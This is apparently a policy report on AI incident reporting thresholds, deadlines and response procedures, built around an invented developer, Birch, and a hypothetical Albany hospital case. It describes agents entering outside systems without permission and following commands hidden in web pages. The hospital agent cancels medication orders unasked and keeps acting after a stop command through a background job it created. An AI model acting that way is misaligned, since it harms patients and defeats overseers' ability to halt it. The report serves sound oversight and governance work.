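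The remaining option is voluntary reporting with legal protection. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes continuous information sharing, which flows in several directions, from formal notification to an authority. Protected reports belong with information sharing. At its best, this design would produce the candid explanations that lawyers remove from compulsory notices. Hoefer cites work by GovAI, a think tank, that recommends covering near misses and encouraging candid, early reports. The obvious risk is that developers report nothing. Arnold and Llerena observe that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. Voluntary reporting would probably produce between dozens and a few hundred reports a year, mostly from developers that already publish.

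The 2026 incidents allow a rough comparison of reporting speed. The second column assumes a deadline of 72 hours after discovery, and the third assumes a summary sent after the quarter ends.

| Incident | Mandatory notice due | Quarterly summary | First known notice in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 23 | After September 30 | By July 21 |
| Medicare portal | August 4–September 3 | After September 30 | September 10 |
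| Anthropic's three break-ins | July 27 | After September 30 | July 27 |
| Philadelphia tip | October 1 | After September 30 | October 7 |

Voluntary notice came as quickly as mandatory notice would have in the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's break-ins, but more slowly in the other two incidents. Four incidents are too few for a firm conclusion, and all four are ones that developers chose to disclose. Judging by the dates, though, a compulsory deadline would probably help most with incidents that look minor to the developer. Quarterly summaries would be far too slow for anyone whose systems an agent had entered.

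### A workable threshold

The best arrangement is therefore to divide the events among the designs. Developers should have to give prompt notice of unauthorized actions, put blocked attempts and harmless failures in quarterly summaries, and have a protected channel for anything else. The difficult cases are near misses in which almost every safeguard failed. A clause could cover them like this:

> A developer must report when an AI agent enters, alters or sends false information to an outside system without the owner's permission. It must also report any attempt to do so that only chance or a single remaining safeguard prevented. The duty applies whether or not anyone was harmed. It does not apply if a user deliberately directed the agent to do this, if the action stayed inside a test environment built to allow it, or if the agent only breached a website's terms of use.

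The clause applies whether or not the model was deceptive or catastrophic risk increased. It covers all four incidents in the tables, and the visa forms if they contained false information. It also covers an agent that follows commands an attacker hid in a web page, a case the federal guidance leaves out of its definition. The exemption for users leaves deliberate misuse to separate rules.

Hazel's blocked login would be reportable if the firewall was the last barrier, but not if there was a second, independent barrier behind it. This gives developers a reason to build the second barrier. Two safeguards that depend on the same configuration file should count as one, because one mistake in that file would disable both. Hazel's open firewall would go in the quarterly summary, since the agent never attempted anything.

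A developer should have 72 hours to report a completed action and could report attempts quarterly. Events with the same cause should need only one notice. Anthropic, for instance, would have sent one notice about the four test runs that hit the same organization. About half of the 30 accounts in TechRadar's count reached an outside party, which suggests around 45 prompt notices a year, or about 120 if the same share applies to the author's higher tally. A small team could read that many, though the number will grow as developers run more agents and search their logs more thoroughly.

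The developer should also have to tell the owner of the affected system by the same deadline. The state laws don't require this, though the owner usually needs the information most. A victim such as Hugging Face could file its own report in New York, but the office must review developers' reports and may ignore others. A victim may also not know whose agent broke in.

None of this would have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic noticed the Philadelphia tip. To shorten such delays, the law would also have to require developers to search, at least weekly, the logs of agents that can reach the internet or could if a safeguard failed. Developers could automate most of the search and use any attempts or open connections it found to compile the figures for the quarterly summary.

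## Running the first 72 hours and the reports that follow

When a log search or a customer's call turns up a possible incident, the developer rarely knows what caused it. Staff have to stop the harm, keep the evidence and work out whether a notice is due, often on the same day.

The most detailed official guide is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the voluntary federal guidance of October 16. Its ten practices cover five stages: preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The agencies wrote it mainly for companies that train or test agents with little human supervision, but say it may also suit companies that deploy them. It leaves the timetable and the choice of decision-maker largely to the developer.

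Developers' published frameworks tend to be brief on this subject, and the two described here don't give a duty engineer enough detail to run a weekend incident. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since rewritten, Anthropic promised procedures and exercises for three scenarios: a pause in training, a security incident involving model weights, and a severe jailbreak of a deployed model. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 listed steps for an imminent threat, including notifying law enforcement, cutting off the accounts involved and temporarily shutting down the system.

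New York law requires a large developer to follow its framework, so if the framework promises escalation "within one hour", escalating after 61 minutes is a violation. Birch, the invented large developer, therefore publishes deadlines that a night shift can meet, such as four hours for telling the legal team, and keeps tighter targets in an internal manual.

### Birch's timetable

Most of Birch's times run from the first alert, so staff can start work before anyone has settled whether the law applies.

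| Latest time | Step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour after the first alert | Stop the agent, suspend similar agents, copy the logs | Duty engineer, alone |
| 2 hours | Give a first severity rating | Incident lead on duty |
| 4 hours | Tell the legal team and, for the top rating, the chair of the board's safety committee | Incident lead |
| 12 hours | Warn an authority if anyone is in danger; call affected customers | Incident lead, with the duty lawyer |
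| 24 hours | Record a first decision on reportability; repeat it daily and after each important new fact | General counsel |
| 48 hours after the first fact that could start a legal deadline | File, with the unknowns marked | General counsel, or the duty lawyer by default |
| Daily until the cause is clear | Update the fact sheet and amend notices | Incident lead |
| 30 days after the cause is clear | Give a final account to the board and to every authority that received a notice | Head of safety |

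The duty engineer needs authority to act alone because agents work quickly. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a May workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. The October guidance recommends choosing responses to particular scenarios in advance and automating their enforcement. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* explains that turning off one machine may not be enough, since an agent can keep working through other tools and services. Under Birch's manual, the engineer therefore revokes the agent's credentials as well as stopping the session.

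An engineer who restarts a failed agent to see what went wrong can destroy the evidence, and the model may behave differently the second time. National Law Review reports that the guidance calls for preserving the model weights, the agent's environment, network logs and the actions that safeguards rejected. Staff should also ask the customer for its logs. A TechRadar columnist advises treating an agent's account of its actions as a claim and the receiving system's log as independent evidence.

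The agencies recommend severity scoring but leave a common scale to future work, so each developer has to write its own. Birch uses three levels, and the incident lead chooses one based on the worst plausible outcome given the facts so far. An agent that disrupts a hospital gets the top rating even if no one has reported an injury. A second person must agree before the lead lowers a rating.

The record of whether an incident is reportable should fit on one page. It lists each condition in the legal definition, marked "yes", "no" or "unknown", and includes the time, the evidence and the name of the person deciding. For any unknown that could change the result, it also lists who will resolve it and by when.

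### Who decides and who can overrule them

Mondaq advises general counsel to make one executive responsible for reporting and to define "discover" before an incident happens. Birch gives the job to its general counsel and treats an incident as discovered when any employee learns the decisive facts, even if that employee doesn't realize their legal importance.

At Birch, the general counsel, the head of safety and the head of security can each order a notice alone, but the chief executive and the chair of the board's safety committee must both agree in writing to stop one. Birch makes filing the easier choice because an unnecessary notice takes an hour's work and perhaps an awkward call with the agency, while a missing one is a violation. If nobody has decided by the internal 48-hour limit, the duty lawyer files.

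The New York State Senate's text of the Act already requires a large developer to give the state a first, second and third contact for official inquiries. Birch uses the same three people for its weekend rota, and gives each of them a login for the state's portal and authority to file.

The person who decides whether an incident is reportable is sometimes implicated in it. A general counsel who had approved a deployment over a safety objection, for example, would have a reason to conclude that nothing reportable had happened. Anyone who approved the deployment or ignored a warning about it therefore passes the decision to the next person on the rota, and the log records the handover. If the chief executive is implicated, an independent director takes over their part in any decision to stop a notice.

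The committee chair is told about a top-rated incident within four hours, and the whole committee is told within 24 hours. The notice does not need the committee's approval, because gathering directors on a Sunday could take most of a day.

### The Albany hospital

On Friday, January 8, 2027, an agent running on Birch's newest frontier model is managing medication schedules at a hospital in Albany, New York. At 9 a.m. it starts cancelling orders it has classed as duplicates, though nobody asked it to. A pharmacist presses the stop button at 9:12, but orders keep disappearing. At 9:40 the hospital revokes the agent's access, the cancellations end, and nurses switch to paper charts. The hospital phones Birch at 9:50 and mentions that it installed new records software overnight, which might be the cause.

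Birch's support desk alerts the incident lead and the legal team at 10:05. By 10:30 Birch has suspended the agent at the 11 other hospitals that use it. Nobody knows of an injury yet, so on a literal reading no critical safety incident has occurred and no 24-hour warning is due. Even so, Birch calls the state health department at 11:30 because patients may be missing doses.

At 2 p.m. on Saturday, the hospital tells Birch that a patient missed an insulin dose and is in intensive care. Birch calls the health department again because a 24-hour warning would be due by 2 p.m. on Sunday if other patients were still in danger. These calls do not replace the 72-hour report, according to the state office's web page, which Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) summarizes.

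At 10 a.m. on Monday, the hospital's logs show that the agent cancelled the patient's insulin order at 9:21 through a background job it had created. The stop button had ended only the main session.

Birch has signed the EU code, and its parent company is listed in New York. The deadlines depend on which of these facts started them:

| Rule | Earliest plausible trigger | Due | Latest plausible trigger | Due |
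|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Reasonable belief, Saturday 2 p.m. | Tuesday, January 12, 2 p.m. | Determination, Monday 10 a.m. | Thursday, January 14, 10 a.m. |
| Illinois | Reasonable belief, Saturday 2 p.m. | Tuesday, January 12, 2 p.m. | Reasonable belief, Monday 10 a.m. | Thursday, January 14, 10 a.m. |
| California | Discovery on Saturday | January 24 | Discovery on Monday | January 26 |
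| EU code, for serious harm to health | Awareness of the model's role on Saturday | January 24 | Awareness on Monday | January 26 |
| EU code, for serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure | Awareness on Friday | January 10 | Awareness on Monday | January 13 |
| SEC Item 1.05, if it applies | Finding of materiality on Monday | January 15 | No finding | No filing |

Birch knew on Friday that the cancellations had stopped when the hospital revoked the agent's access. Once it also knew about the injury, it probably had enough for a reasonable belief. Birch could argue that New York's reporting period began only on Monday, because until then the new records software was another possible cause. The safe deadline in both New York and Illinois is still Tuesday at 2 p.m., since neither law makes an exception for weekends.

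It's less certain whether the event is reportable, because the state laws don't define loss of control. Birch could say that the hospital regained control in 28 minutes, or that the stop button was faulty. But Birch should report it, because an agent kept cancelling orders after a person told it to stop, through a job that nobody had requested.

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't say whether the harm must happen in Europe, so a signatory that sells the same model there would be sensible to report the incident. The hospital had restored the orders by Friday evening, so the disruption was reversible and the two-day deadline probably doesn't apply. If some records had been permanently lost, Birch would have had a much harder decision to make by Sunday.

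The SEC rule probably doesn't apply either, because Birch's agent disrupted somebody else's systems and had valid access to them. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic and Microsoft both described a similar gap to NIST, where federal definitions of a cyber incident don't fit an authorized agent that causes harm. If losing hospital customers would matter to investors, the parent may still want to disclose the incident under another item. If it found a material cybersecurity incident only on Wednesday, January 13, the filing would be due on January 20, because Monday the 18th is a federal holiday.

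### The first notice and its amendment

Birch files in New York at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before the hospital's logs arrive. The notice follows the four items in the statute and separates what Birch has confirmed from what others have told it:

> 1. *Date of the incident.* January 8, 2027, from about 9:00 to 9:40 a.m.
>
> 2. *Why it qualifies.* We are reporting a possible loss of control of a frontier model causing bodily injury. An agent may have continued to act after a stop command, and a patient later became seriously ill. We have not confirmed that the model caused the illness.
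>
> 3. *What happened.* The agent was managing medication schedules at a hospital in Albany. We have confirmed that the hospital sent a stop command at 9:12 and revoked the agent's access at 9:40. The hospital reports that medication orders disappeared until 9:40 and that one patient missed an insulin dose. We do not know whether the agent or a software update cancelled the orders. On January 11 we expect to receive logs that should answer this. We have suspended the agent at all 12 hospitals that use it.
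>
> 4. *Internal use.* No, a customer was using the model.

"Not known" is more useful to the agency if Birch adds the date it expects to have an answer. Birch should avoid writing "no evidence that the model caused the injury", which would be literally true on Sunday only because nobody had read the hospital's logs.

Birch's lawyers may worry that item 2 is an admission of liability. The Act expressly lets a large developer argue later that another person, entity or factor was responsible, so Birch could file on Sunday and still blame the records software if the logs supported that.

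On Monday at 3 p.m., Birch files an amendment:

> *Amendment 1, January 11, 2027.* In item 3 of our notice, we said we did not know what had cancelled the orders. Hospital logs show that the agent cancelled them through a background job it had created without instruction. The stop command did not end that job. We now believe that the model caused the patient to miss the dose. We do not yet know why the agent created the job and will report again by January 18. Items 1 and 4 stand.

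An amendment should quote or describe the statement it corrects and leave the original in the record. If Birch has already reported to the EU, it should correct that report on the same day, because a regulator who found that Birch had corrected only one of the notices would reasonably ask why.

Federal agencies may also want a copy. Hoefer reports that Emil Michael, a senior Department of War official, will design the White House task force's system for receiving incident reports from developers. CISA already has a voluntary online form that takes about 30 minutes, but it covers malware, hacking, insider threats and attempts to trick people, according to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026). None of these categories describes an authorized agent that exceeded its task. The voluntary channels at NIST and the NSA fit better, because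 reports under the October guidance should explain what the agent did without permission.

### Restarting the agent and closing the case

The October guidance recommends checking, before a restart, that monitors, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits all work. It also suggests replaying the incident to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it. Birch would feed the hospital's Friday schedule to the agent in a test environment, let it create the background job, and press stop. If that did not stop the job, the agent would stay off at all 12 hospitals.

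Someone senior should then sign the restart decision. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want deployments to start or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. At Birch, the head of safety signs rather than the sales director, who would be under pressure from 12 waiting customers.

The final account gives the cause, a full timeline, the changes Birch has made and the risk that remains. It also lists every notice with its filing time and corrects any errors in them.

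### How the process fails

A process can look complete on paper and still fail at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. Each of these failures leaves signs that a reviewer can look for:

| Failure | How it shows | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has authority to decide | Messages asking who can approve a notice; hours with no entry in the decision log | Phone the rota at night and ask whoever answers to open the state portal |
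| Lawyers delay the finding | Engineers name the likely cause days before the recorded decision | Compare the first such message with the decision log; file by default at 48 hours |
| Filings contradict one another | Different times, causes or numbers for the same event | Draw every filing from one numbered fact sheet; have someone who wrote none of them compare them |
| Customers or contractors know first | A support ticket or news story predates the first internal alert | Send a test report through each public contact route every month |
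| The notice leaks security details | It contains passwords, server names or an unrepaired weakness | Have a security engineer read each draft; send technical details separately after the repair |

Delay by lawyers is the hardest failure to prevent because some legal caution is justified. National Law Review notes that the guidance does not address legal privilege, and recommends running investigations under counsel's direction where appropriate. Birch keeps two files so that legal work doesn't delay the notice. Engineers write a factual timeline that goes into the notice. Lawyers keep their advice about liability in a separate, privileged file, and may not hold back the timeline while they work on that advice.

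Accurate notices can still appear to contradict each other. Birch might tell New York that the disruption lasted 40 minutes, counting from the first cancellation, and tell the EU that it lasted 28, counting from the stop command. An investigator comparing the two notices will suspect a mistake or a lie. The fact sheet should define each number once.

Outsiders often learn of an incident first, as Hugging Face did in July. TechRadar's columnist also notes that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. The October guidance recommends a channel through which affected outsiders can report incidents, but the people answering it need to recognize an incident when they hear about one. If Birch's support desk had logged the Albany call as a billing problem, the legal team might not have heard about it until Monday. Contracts also help, and participants in NIST's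 May workshop wanted stronger terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov. Birch's contracts with hospitals and testing firms require a phone call within two hours of any unexplained action by an agent.

Deciding when to disclose security details takes judgment. Birch had already suspended every copy of the agent with that weakness, so it could mention the background job in Monday's amendment. If the agent had still been running at 11 hospitals, Birch should have written only that the stop command had failed and explained by phone how it failed.

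### A timed exercise

The best check is an unannounced exercise on a Saturday. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, promotes tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an invented AI failure. One begins when a data scientist finds bias in a tool that detects fake videos. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* recommends agreeing beforehand on what counts as success and recording how long each decision takes. In its example, an analyst spots an intruder but doesn't know who can approve disabling the account.

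Birch's version lasts three hours. A caller posing as a hospital manager reports missing orders. After 30 minutes the organizers announce that the general counsel is on a flight. At one hour the caller reports an injury, and at 90 minutes an old email shows that the next person on the rota approved the deployment. At two hours someone posing as a reporter phones with details that contradict the fact sheet.

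Birch passes if staff suspend the test agent within 30 minutes, someone with authority takes over within 15 minutes of each change, and a draft notice with all four items is ready at the end. A reviewer marks every sentence in the draft that the evidence doesn't support. Each delay gets a correction, an owner and a date, and the next exercise repeats the step that failed. If everybody passes an exercise twice in a row, it is probably too easy.

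### From the incident log to the annual certificate

Birch closes each incident with an entry listing the framework commitments that the incident tested. The legal team heard about the Albany incident 15 minutes after the first alert, within the promised four hours. Birch filed in New York 28 hours after the earliest plausible trigger. An injury doesn't by itself make a certificate of compliance false, because Birch may have followed every commitment and still had an accident. But if its framework had promised that users could always stop an agent, the incident would also be an exception, and Birch would have to judge whether it was material.

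Birch's certificate would be due 15 months after the incident, so the entry should link to the logs, the decision pages and every version of the notice. Before anyone signs, a reviewer should check the year's incident log against the notices, support tickets and staff complaints. The reviewer should also reread some of the decisions not to file, since a missed notice could make the certificate false.

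PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would require a senior officer to certify filings and would fine developers up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. If "filings" includes incident notices, an officer might have to certify one soon after the incident, before anyone knows the cause. The officer should then certify only that the notice fairly states what the developer knew at that time, since stricter wording would give the company a reason to delay the notice until it had more evidence.
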